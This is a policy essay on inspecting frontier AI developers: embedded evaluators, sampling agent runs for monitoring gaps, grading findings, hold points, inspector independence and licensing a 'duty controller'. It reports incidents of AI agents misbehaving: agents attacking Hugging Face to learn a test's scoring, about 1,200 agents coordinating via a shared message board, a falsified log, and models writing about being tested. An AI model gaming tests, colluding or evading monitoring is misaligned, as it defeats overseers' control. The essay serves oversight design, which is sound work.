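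## What an inspection regime for frontier AI would need

The right to enter an AI company is of little use to inspectors who do not know what to examine. Nuclear inspectors have a detailed procedure for each part of a plant. AI has nothing as complete, but three proposals from 2026 cover much of what inspectors would need. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists seven questions for a developer and its outside assessors to settle: what the assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms they work, what they publish, and whom they alert to a serious problem. Under Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), assessors would try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Brundage and colleagues (2026) grade audits by how far outsiders can rely on them.

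All three proposals are mainly about private assessors. A regulator could borrow much of their detail but would have to add grades for its findings and the power to stop work.

### Training, agents, weights and incidents

Testing only the finished model comes too late for some dangers, because a model could do harm inside the company long before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A finished model may also show fewer warning signs than an unfinished one. Charnock and colleagues report that during one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. If a model later stopped writing about being tested but behaved no differently, someone who tested only the final version would miss the warning.

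Inspectors would want copies of the model saved during training, a random selection of the tasks it practised on, and the rules for rewarding its answers. Apollo Research would also look at how the developer responded to warning signs. Small mistakes in the rewards can weaken other safeguards. Anthropic reported that a technical error had let a model's private reasoning influence its rewards in 8% of training episodes. Such an error could teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless, and developers rely on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

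For a developer's internal agents, inspectors need to know whether monitoring covers each agent's work, whether it recognises harmful behaviour, and whether someone reviews the alarms in time. Reviewing alarms is easy to neglect. Charnock and colleagues found that METR did not mention it in the account of its three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic has said it has not extensively evaluated human review of alarms. Inspectors would also test the safeguards that restrict an agent when monitoring fails, such as a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) or limits on the passwords and computing power it can get. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes.

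Charnock and colleagues would start inspections with monitoring, controls on agents and the behaviour of models, and would pilot inspections of the security of model weights. Brundage and colleagues include information security from the start, along with misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms such as addiction to AI. Covering weight security from the start seems better, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. But inspectors would have to try breaking into live systems to test the defences, and an attacker who stole their list of weaknesses could use it.

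Incident records would help inspectors decide where to look, if companies kept them. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes auditing a university's chatbot that was meant to answer general questions but had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no record of it. August asks every client for records of such near misses, and most have none, whereas staff at a reactor log even a dripping pipe.

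Frontier developers may have too many incidents for inspectors to read them all. According to August, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands by late September. Inspectors could check a sample to see whether staff had judged each incident's seriousness correctly and fixed its cause.

### Checking claims or searching freely

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make if it is to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that its developer uses to align or control it or its successors:

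1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it during internal use.
4. Someone would notice if a model reasoned about it.

A developer can fail an inspection against claims this specific. A single counterexample disproves the third claim, however good the developer's policies look. But inspectors who check only claims may miss dangers that no claim covers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how a test calculated its scores, and a company lawyer could argue that this was cheating rather than subversion.

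Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check the company's claims, compare its practices with outside standards, and choose their own measures. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have room to find problems that nobody expected. A regulator could combine these approaches by having inspectors check at least a fixed list of claims and reserving some of their time for whatever looks odd to them.

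A deeper disagreement concerns how much any inspection can prove. Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels". At the first, which is the best of current practice, auditors spend limited time on a particular system and depend heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, they see more private information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so Brundage and colleagues recommend the first for frontier AI in general and recommend that the leading developers move to the second soon.

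Verifying Apollo Research's third claim, that no model ever attempted subversion, would arguably require an inspection close to the fourth level. Today, assessors can disprove the claim but cannot confirm it. A regulator should therefore publish the level of each inspection alongside the result, so that nobody takes a three-week inspection that found nothing as proof that there was nothing to find.

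### Access, and records worth having access to

Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as the developer's staff who do similar work. Assessors would use systems, people and documents together, so that they could check each against the others. They might read in a policy that monitoring covers every agent, find by testing the system that it does not, and learn from an engineer that one team turned it off to save money. The developer would have to grant any further request unless it gave a specific reason for refusing.

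AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, asks for similar access, including to the offices where senior staff assess risks and to candid one-to-one conversations with employees. Some employees will say less with an assessor in the room, or move the discussion to a channel the assessor can't see. A legal duty not to mislead inspectors would help, as would protection for employees who approach them privately.

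Equal access cannot give inspectors anything the company's own staff do not have. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI had already deactivated the main model, and the investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, partly because of resets to the computing environments. A right of access therefore needs to come with a duty to keep records. The law could require developers to store agents' logs where the agents cannot alter them, and to preserve any model involved in a serious incident until inspectors agree that it no longer needs to be kept.

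### A routine programme

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors stay permanently, because monitoring systems and agents' permissions change all the time. Brundage and colleagues would instead have auditors examine slow-moving matters such as safety culture in depth from time to time, review major changes and incidents as they happen, and leave fast-changing systems to continuous automated checks. The second plan needs fewer people, which matters because so few are qualified. But automated checks detect only what someone programmed them to look for, so a small permanent team is probably worth having at each of the largest developers, with specialists visiting as they do at reactors.

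A resident team might spend its mornings reviewing the previous night's alarms and changes to agents' permissions, and the rest of the day testing one safeguard. A serious incident, a large jump in a model's abilities, or a change to the monitoring system would bring in more people. Residents could often see such events for themselves, whereas visiting assessors would depend on the developer to report them.

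Surprise visits are standard in food inspection and nuclear safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that such visits could be expensive for an AI company, which may have to arrange supervision and equipment at short notice or even pause a training run. Most of that cost disappears if inspectors already have desks and log-ins at the company. They could then sample agents' logs at any hour without staff having to let them in.

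Inspection results should also expire. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when they no longer hold. For example, a conclusion that monitoring works would lapse when the developer replaced the monitor.

### How many agent runs to check

Suppose a developer says it monitors all 50,000 runs that its internal agents complete each day. An inspector wants to check this by picking runs at random and looking for each one in the monitoring records.

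The inspector should pick runs from the record of which jobs used the company's chips. This record exists for billing and scheduling, so it includes jobs whether or not anyone monitored them. The monitoring system's list must not be used, because it contains only monitored runs.

If a share *p* of runs is not monitored, a run picked at random has a 1 − *p* chance of being monitored. An inspector who picks *n* runs at random has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing only monitored runs and missing the problem.

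| Share of runs that escape monitoring | Chance that 30 runs miss the problem | Chance that 200 runs miss it | Chance that 3,000 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 29% | 0.03% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 74% | 13% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 97% | 82% | 5% |

A sample of 30 runs is thus too small even for a fairly large gap, while 200 will almost certainly reveal a gap of 4%. If the gap is only 0.1%, 200 runs will usually reveal nothing. An inspector who wants a 95% chance of finding a gap needs about 3/*p* runs, or 3,000 for a gap of 0.1%. Matching 3,000 job numbers against a log is easy to automate, but reading 3,000 transcripts for signs of bad behaviour would take a huge amount of work, and a reader could still miss some of those signs.

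Even a small gap in monitoring can matter, depending on which activity it leaves out. OpenAI had reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Suppose that in the invented company, 500 of the 50,000 daily runs are hacking tests, and all 50 unmonitored runs are among them. Unmonitored runs then make up 0.1% of all runs but 10% of hacking tests. If the inspector suspects hacking tests and picks 30 of them at random, the chance of missing every unmonitored run is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This is much better than picking 200 runs at random from the full set. But if the inspector suspects the wrong group, the 30 runs will include no unmonitored ones. This is a good reason to divide the runs into groups by risk, sample each group separately and keep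 some fully random picks.

### Grading what they find

If an inspector samples 200 runs and finds eight unmonitored, the true share of unmonitored runs is probably between about 2% and 8%. At 4%, the share in the sample, roughly 2,000 runs a day would escape monitoring, or 730,000 a year.

For a reactor, the NRC would estimate how much the fault had increased the yearly chance of core damage and assign a colour based on that estimate. A similar estimate for AI would start with the chance that an unmonitored run leads to serious harm. If that chance is one in a million, the company can expect such harm about once every 16 months, compared with once in almost 1,400 years if it is one in a billion. Nobody has the data to tell which estimate is closer, and a factor of 1,000 is enough to move a reactor finding from Green to Red.

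More data would not fully solve this, because the chance varies so much between tasks. Very roughly one in a hundred of the agents taking OpenAI's hacking test joined the attack, and the rate for agents that tidy spreadsheets must be far lower. Unlike pumps, agents can also influence one another through what they write, as those on the message board did, so a calculation that treats runs as independent could be badly wrong.

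A regulator would therefore have to grade by rule, as the NRC does for security and emergency planning. The rules could depend on what the agents could reach and whether another safeguard was in place to stop them, both of which an inspector can establish. One possible scale has four grades.

| Grade | What inspectors established | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A safeguard failed, but the agents had no route to weights, training systems or the internet | The developer fixes it, and inspectors check at the next quarterly review |
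| 2 | Agents had such a route, but another safeguard blocked it and passed a test | The developer has two weeks to fix it, and inspectors repeat the test |
| 3 | Agents had such a route and no working safeguard blocked it | Those runs stop until a repair passes a test |
| 4 | An agent caused serious harm, or managers hid a failure | All similar work stops while the regulator investigates |

In the example, the eight runs took place in a sandbox that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The inspector tests whether an agent can get out of the sandbox. If it can't, the finding is grade 2. If it can, the finding is grade 3, and the developer has to stop that kind of run the same day.

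With rules like these, a company can't get a better grade by hiring an analyst to argue that the risk was 0.6 in a million instead of 5.9, though it can still argue about what counts as a "route". The rules are also crude, because 20 unmonitored runs get the same grade as 2,000, and any target the rule-writers forgot, such as a customer's systems, isn't covered. The regulator could give repeated or widespread faults a more serious grade, and would have to revise the list after every serious incident. The grades would be comparable between companies, whereas most current safety reports are hard to compare.

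### Hold points and the power to stop

The three proposals are weakest on what happens after a bad finding. Charnock and colleagues would have assessors raise it first with a senior employee responsible for safety, then with the board and, if that failed, with a government body. None of those steps obliges anyone to stop work. METR's time at Anthropic is evidence that a willing company can respond quickly. One bug had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of hearing about it. But inspectors need powers mainly for unwilling companies, or for when a willing company is rushing to launch.

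An earlier proposal, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), went much further. It argued that regulators should halt development if tests show unacceptable danger, or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. One such assumption is that the testers got the model to show everything it could do. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a British hold point does. But the paper also concluded that developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions well, so the rule, applied strictly in 2024, would probably have stopped frontier development altogether. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature should decide it openly rather than cause it unintentionally through a testing rule.

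A more modest regime would need a few hold points that a careful developer can pass. Release is an obvious one, and first use inside the company is another, but models change too often for officials to approve every version. Officials could instead tie hold points to the permissions given to agents. For example, a developer would need the regulator's agreement before letting agents start training runs on their own or change the code of the system that monitors them. Such steps are less frequent than new versions, and they increase the danger most.

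Between hold points, inspectors need a way to stop an activity immediately. A resident inspector may be the first to see a problem, but a mistaken order to stop could be very expensive. The regulator could let a resident suspend a particular group of agents for 24 hours and require a senior official to confirm anything longer. Suspending agents costs much less than halting a large training run, because the company can use the chips for other work.

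### Keeping inspectors independent

The AI Evaluator Forum asks that no developer own or govern an assessor, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on its findings. Apollo Research also bars employees from assessing companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules address the crudest conflicts of interest, but they do not stop a developer from choosing an assessor known to be lenient and paying it a flat fee. Gujarat's polluting plants got flattering audits in much the same way.

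Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Fully random assignment, as in the Gujarat trial, would be awkward because there are so few qualified organisations and each is good at different things. A regulator could still choose at random among those able to do each job, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat one test in five.

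Staff rotation is harder for AI than for reactors. An assessor may need months to learn how a company's systems fit together, and by then the systems have changed. Charnock and colleagues suggest that where there are too few people to rotate, assessors based elsewhere could regularly review the findings of those stationed at the developer. They also favour a cooling-off period before an assessor can join the developer or a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Brundage and colleagues would also make people who leave a developer wait before auditing it, so that they don't audit recent colleagues. Barring assessors from the best-paying employers for a year will put off good candidates, and the government may have to pay them for that year.

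Comparing companies is a cheap safeguard against capture. An inspector who has spent three years at one developer may come to think that a two-week delay in reviewing alarms is normal, unless they also see four other companies do it in a day. METR's study of four developers in early 2026 found that they varied in how thoroughly they tracked agents' use of computing power, which nobody could have learned by studying only one of them.

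Publication lets everyone else see such comparisons. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, in which the developer can remove sensitive information but not criticism, and the assessor says whether the cuts affect the conclusions. They say an "exit clause" letting a developer block publication might persuade more companies to take part, but they recommend against letting developers block findings. They are right, because a company would use the clause when the findings were worst. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announced a four-month project by six assessors at OpenAI, treats Apollo's right to publicly describe the limits of its own work as essential.

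### Secrets

Developers have good reasons to worry about letting inspectors in. An inspector might take a valuable method to a competitor, or lose a laptop that gives hackers access to the developer's systems. Written findings can also end up in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach.

Working on site reduces the risk from hackers, because inspectors can use the developer's own machines and the developer need not open its systems to the internet. In American patent cases, experts similarly read the other side's source code on a secured computer, take no copies and sign a log. Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor with a cooling-off period may be less likely to leak secrets to a competitor than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join one immediately. Cooling-off periods are a good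 safeguard for commercial secrets but do little about spies, so inspectors with access to model weights would also need security vetting.

Some tests can protect both sides' secrets by technical means. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Both sides approved the software in advance. The encrypted questions and the model's weights then went into a sealed-off part of Google's hardware, and only the institute could decrypt and grade the answers. The institute never saw the weights, and Google could not train the model to pass because it never saw the questions. This method suits a fixed set of questions put to a finished model, but an inspector trying to find out why 2,000 runs went unmonitored would need to look around more freely.

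Security measures can also get in the way of inspection. If the developer logs everything an inspector opens, its managers can see what the inspector suspects and prepare an answer. An outside custodian could hold those logs and release them only if there were signs of a leak. Companies would also be less frank with inspectors if inspection reports could be used against them in private lawsuits. Congress could bar that use, but this would take evidence away from people the companies had harmed.

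### Private, national or foreign inspectors

Private assessors have most of the scarce skills. Officials can have the power to enter sites and stop work, but they may face political pressure. The obvious combination is for officials to hold these powers and hire private specialists to do much of the testing. The specialists would then have a right of entry through the regulator, and they would work for it rather than for the developer.

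Neither kind of inspector can reassure another country. The AI Frontiers commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes verifying an agreed slowdown through "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to code, staff communications, work logs and records of computing use, and could question employees. For example, they could examine the jobs using the most computing power to check that AI agents were not doing banned research on better AI. To find secret projects, the two governments would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips at declared sites, and look at satellite images and electricity use.

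An obvious objection is that inspection would reveal each side's trade secrets to its rival. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal these secrets easily, through hackers or bribed employees. This is only partly convincing, because an inspector with access to the whole code repository would get nearly everything, while a spy gets fragments, at some risk. The country that is ahead would also give away more than it receives. The reply is more convincing if both governments fear a race more than they value the lead.

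The commentary's precedent is nuclear arms control, under which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But those inspectors could count covered warheads without learning how to build one. An inspector who has to judge whether an experiment would make AI more capable needs to understand the experiment.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, counted who inspects under 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms-control agreements. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements, so Whole-Lab Inspection would follow the usual pattern. In agreements among many countries, the parties did so in only 53% of arrangements, and international bodies did most of the rest. These bodies carried out nine of the 13 "challenge" inspections, which investigate a suspected violation,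 although they ran only 21% of all the arrangements. This suggests that countries want a neutral inspector when a violation is suspected, though 13 is a small number and the counts do not show which inspections worked.

Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments inspect domestic laboratories in the near term while they build up an international inspectorate. Domestic inspection is sensible, but it does not really follow from the treaties, because a company inspected by its own government is in a different position from a country that has agreed to let a rival inspect it.

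An international inspectorate would take a long time to build. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examined 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. One tool is a complete list of the nuclear material at each site. The AI version would be a list of every chip in a data centre, and Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one. Krawec rates a shared database of public information on AI models and hardware as much more feasible, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

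The IAEA looks for contradictions between what a country declares, what its inspectors find and what is publicly known. National inspectors could start doing the same with AI developers immediately. If a developer declares 100,000 chips but its site draws enough electricity for 150,000, inspectors should go and count the chips.

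## Which AI staff could be licensed, and how

Inspectors can check whether an AI developer's monitoring works, but one of the developer's employees has to decide what to do if it raises an alarm. The United States licenses the people who make such decisions at nuclear reactors, while an AI developer can assign anyone to make them.

### Jobs that resemble a control room

An examination suits a job if a mistake can do serious harm before anyone else can correct it, and if experts can agree, at least afterwards, on the right decision, so that examiners have a standard to mark against.

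Monitoring internal AI agents fits this description fairly well, and so does leading the response when agents or intruders do something they should not. People in both jobs have to diagnose a problem from incomplete information and act within minutes or hours.

Guarding model weights matters just as much, but most of the work is building defences in advance. An exam could be useful for anyone who approves requests to copy the weights. For the rest of the security staff, background checks are probably more useful, because an employee who steals the weights may know the rules well.

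Authorising a large training run, or approving a model for internal use, is a slower decision. A senior manager makes it over days or weeks with plenty of advice, so a timed drill would test the wrong thing. The rules for British banks are a better guide. Since 2016, regulators have had to approve people before they take certain senior jobs at a bank, and each of these managers has a written statement of their responsibilities. For a wider group of risky jobs, the bank itself must certify at least once a year that the holder is fit for the work. An AI regulator could similarly approve the executive who signs off training runs, so that one person, rather than a committee, is answerable for the decision after an accident. The developer could certify the engineers who carry out the runs.

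Research is poorly suited to this kind of licence, because a researcher trying a new training method is finding out what happens and has no fixed procedure to follow. But the developer could require a licensed colleague's approval before the researcher gives an agent new passwords or runs it on 10,000 chips.

### An illustration: the duty controller

The design below for a "duty controller" is an illustration, and no developer or regulator has adopted it. The controller works at an invented company whose internal agents complete 50,000 runs a day. One controller is on shift at all times and can halt any of the agents.

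Reactor trainers begin with a job and task analysis, rating each task by difficulty, importance and frequency. Tasks that are important but rare need the most repeat practice, because staff don't learn them from daily work. A short version for the duty controller might look like this:

| Task | How often | What the controller must know | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an alarm is serious | Many times a shift | How agents normally behave, and which monitors cover them | Sort recorded alarms |
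| Halt one group of agents | About once a week | Which systems those agents can reach | Do it on a copy of the system, against the clock |
| Cancel agents' passwords and network access | A few times a year | Where the agents could have stored copies of them | Walk-through with an examiner |
| Halt every agent | Perhaps never | What else will stop working, and in what order to act | Simulated incident |
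| Preserve the evidence | After every serious halt | Which records an agent could have altered | Simulated incident |

**Knowledge.** A written exam would cover the third column. Controllers could look up most of it at work, so the exam should focus on what they need to know by heart, such as the first steps in halting all agents.

**Drills.** In a simulated incident, an agent on a hacking test might start writing notes to a shared folder, which other agents then read. No single message looks dangerous, and the alarm list is full of harmless alerts. The candidate has to work out that the agents are cooperating, as about 1,200 agents did at OpenAI in July 2026, and halt them. The screen then shows every agent as stopped, because it shows only that the system has sent the command, but 40 are still running in another data centre. The relief valve's light misled the crew at Three Mile Island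 in the same way. A good candidate would check which chips were still busy before believing the screen. Another drill could include a log that an agent had falsified, as happened at OpenAI.

**Pass standard.** Whatever their average score, candidates would have to pass every critical task, such as halting the cooperating agents within 15 minutes of the first clear sign.

The alarm test could be longer than its reactor equivalent, because developers have many recordings of agents misbehaving. Suppose it includes 10 such recordings among many harmless ones, and candidates must identify at least 9. Someone who normally identifies 95% of them would pass about 91% of the time, and someone who normally identifies 70% would pass about 15% of the time. With 20 such recordings and a pass mark of 18, the stronger candidate's chance of passing would be about the same, at 92%, but the weaker candidate's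 would fall to 4%.

A candidate could get full marks on this test by treating every alarm as serious, so the examiner would also need to limit false alarms. The limit could be fairly generous, because a mistaken halt that left 5,000 chips idle for an hour, at $2 per chip, would cost about $10,000, far less than a mistaken reactor shutdown.

**Renewal.** A reactor operator's licence lasts six years, which would be far too long for controllers. A one-year licence, like the one Congress set for steamboat engineers in 1852, seems reasonable, with a drill every quarter. Controllers should also requalify when the developer replaces its monitoring system.

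**Authority.** The controller could halt any group of agents without asking a manager. The rules would also require a halt in some cases, for example if monitoring failed on agents that could reach model weights and no other safeguard was working. Someone else, from outside the halted team, would have to agree to a restart.

**Protection from dismissal.** American reactor operators lose their licences when they leave the company, which weakens their independence. A controller's licence could have a general part that the holder keeps and a company part that ends with the job. If the developer dismissed or moved a controller who had halted AI agents in the past year, it would have to tell the regulator within a week and show that the halt was not the reason. Controllers' bonuses should not depend on launch dates. A company could still retaliate in other ways, such as giving a controller all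 the night shifts, and no rule is likely to prevent every such reprisal.

The scheme would be small. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or about six after allowing for holidays, illness and training. Five to ten American frontier developers with one post each would need 30 to 60 controllers in total, and a few examiners could test them all.

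### What the law asks of AI staff today

The EU AI Act has rules on staff competence, but none requires staff to be licensed. Article 4 originally required companies that supply or use AI to ensure "to their best extent" that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support AI literacy. Companies no longer have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The change took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026).

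The EU weakened the duty because the stricter version burdened companies, particularly small ones. That makes sense for a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails, but the weaker wording also applies to frontier developers. British nuclear operators, by contrast, may let only suitably qualified and experienced people do work that affects safety.

Two other articles are more demanding. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives their text. Article 14 requires suppliers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, override its output, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training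 and authority", and to support those people.

That is a fair outline of what a duty controller needs, but the Act sets no exam and leaves the employer to decide how much training is enough. It requires a second opinion only when a system identifies someone by their face or another bodily feature. At least two competent people must then normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

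These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A developer's own research agents are not on the high-risk list, so Articles 14 and 26 would generally not cover the people who watch them.

### Certificates and a proposal to license engineers

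Auditors can already take a professional exam in auditing AI. ISACA, an association of computer auditors, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification and answer 90 multiple-choice questions on governance and risk, running AI systems, and audit methods. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance, which concentrates on laws, standards and company policies.

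Such certificates are reasonable evidence that the holder can review a bank's use of a lending model. But a multiple-choice exam cannot test how someone searches a live system, so the certificates are weak evidence that the holder could find an unmonitored agent at a frontier developer.

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, goes much further and proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would discipline its own members and write technical and ethical standards for each field. Sharma argues that engineers either do not know how to build better systems or obey company orders not to build them. A profession, in Sharma's view, could take some control over design away from those companies.

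A licence could help an engineer refuse a bad order, as it may help a reactor operator. But a rule about commercial products could miss agents that a developer uses only internally. It would also cover far more people than those whose jobs resemble a control-room operator's, including engineers whose mistakes would do little harm. And a profession can police itself only if its members are willing to punish colleagues, many of whom may work for the same few companies.

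### Do experts agree on the answers?

An obvious objection to licensing AI staff is that the field has no settled body of knowledge to examine. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this objection. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals, all written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

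Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards they agreed in 49% of the 353 comparisons, so discussion alone did not help. Agreement was higher, at 68%, in the 65 comparisons where a researcher felt strongly confident. For the final test, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal much higher than the other. They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of those choices. The best AI model agreed with 60%.

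The study may exaggerate how much experts disagree, because proposals by a single AI model could be similar in quality and so hard to rank. Some disagreements arose only because a researcher had misread the text, but others were about whether a technique would work at all. A licensing exam question about which safety method is most promising would therefore mostly test whether candidates agreed with the examiner.

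A duty controller doesn't need to answer such questions. Examiners can build drills from past incidents where investigators have established what the agents were doing and what would have stopped them. They could also have several experts mark each recording independently and drop any the experts disagree on. This would make the marking fairer but remove many of the hardest cases, so a pass would be weak evidence of how a controller handles an ambiguous one.

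### Change, cost and automation

Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, write that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

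Short licences and regular drills would help, as would an exam that focuses on habits that stay useful as the technology changes, such as checking one instrument against another. But examiners can only set drills on dangers they have thought of. An exam written for the chatbots of 2023 would probably not have included a thousand agents cooperating through an improvised message board. Regulators should therefore add new drills after every serious incident anywhere in the industry, and developers would have to share the details of those incidents.

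Licensing can also keep out newcomers, and it tends to raise pay and reduce the number of people in an occupation. A narrow licence would add only modestly to a large developer's costs. Six controllers at $500,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 0.3% of a $1 billion budget for AI research and development. A start-up with 20 staff could not afford that, so the requirement should depend on how dangerous a developer's models are.

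*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that US agencies set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by hazard. Licensed controllers could be one of the safeguards at the higher levels. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would be difficult to define for the same reason as an AI equivalent of core damage frequency.

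The hardest objection to licensing controllers is that AI agents may do their work. Nobody can read the output of 50,000 runs a day, so other AI systems already sort the alarms, and a person sees only the ones they pass on. Agents can also do a lot of damage before a controller can open a log.

Reactors have for decades handled the problem of speed by shutting down automatically. At Three Mile Island, the crew caused the damage by overriding automatic pumps. An AI developer could make some halts automatic, let the controller add others, and require two licensed people to agree before anyone cancels an automatic one. The licensing exam would then need to test whether candidates leave a working safeguard alone.

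Examiners could also give the alarm test to the AI systems that sort the alarms, using thousands of recordings instead of 20. They would have to repeat the test after every update and keep the recordings secret, since a developer could otherwise train a system to pass. An AI system has no career to lose if it hides a problem, so a personal licence would not influence it as it might a human. Testing it is more like testing a relief valve than licensing an operator. Someone still has to be responsible for deciding that the system works, and that person could hold a licence.

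### How inspectors qualify

Licensing requires examiners, and a developer with licensed staff still needs inspectors who understand their work. A new NRC reactor inspector typically takes up to two years to qualify. The training combines private study, visits alongside experienced inspectors, and courses at the agency's centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, which has control-room simulators. A panel of senior staff then questions the candidate in person. Until they qualify, trainees may do only limited work without supervision.

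AI inspectors have no established equivalent. The field is so young that the researchers Baig and colleagues called "experienced" had worked in AI safety for between six months and four years. Some of them might have spent less time in the field than a nuclear inspector spends in training.

Governments would struggle to match the salaries that frontier developers pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at frontier developers. Nuclear and chemical inspectors also have fewer private employers competing for them than AI inspectors would. The chemical weapons body limits most staff to seven years, which protects inspectors' independence but also means it loses experienced people.

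Higher pay would not be enough to solve the shortage. METR offers salaries of up to $503,000, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), 金融界's Chinese summary of a Business Insider interview with METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Barnes said that METR, which then had 35 staff, could raise the money to grow many times over but could not find enough candidates.

New laws would increase demand for AI auditors. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill, still under negotiation in mid-November, that would require a yearly compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. If ten developers each had one model to evaluate, they would need about 40 audits and evaluations a year. If each took six people two months, this one state law would require about 40 full-time people, more than METR's entire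 staff in August.

Irwin reports that Representative Sara Jacobs wanted federal legislation to let the government do some of this work while private organisations grew. This would help only if the government could hire people to do the work, and most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000.

Regulators could ease the shortage by dividing up the work. Auditors could match job numbers against a monitoring log, security testers could check whether an agent can escape from a sandbox, and air accident investigators already know how to interview a nervous engineer. Only part of the job, such as judging whether a model is hiding an ability, needs someone who could have been a researcher at a frontier developer. Recruits from other fields would still need some months of training, but there are many more of them available.

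### Who counts as independent?

Recruiting from a small field also creates conflicts of interest. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good, which has long included many who worry about AI.

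One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, is married to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been close-knit and that people who used to work for AI developers are well suited to evaluating models.

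Believing that AI is dangerous may bias how an assessor reads unclear evidence, but it is not a conflict of interest in the usual sense, just as believing that reactors can melt down would not disqualify a nuclear inspector. Family and financial ties are more serious. Gyges notes that even having dated someone under audit would generally count as a conflict for an accountant. A fair rule for AI would require assessors to disclose close relatives' jobs and board seats, including any under discussion, and would bar them from work on those companies.

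Using several organisations would help with both kinds of bias. AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to embed more than one organisation and to encourage them to publish where their conclusions differ. Safety researchers agreed little in Baig and colleagues' study, so a single team's opinion on an uncertain question may depend as much on the team as on the model.

### Accrediting the evaluators

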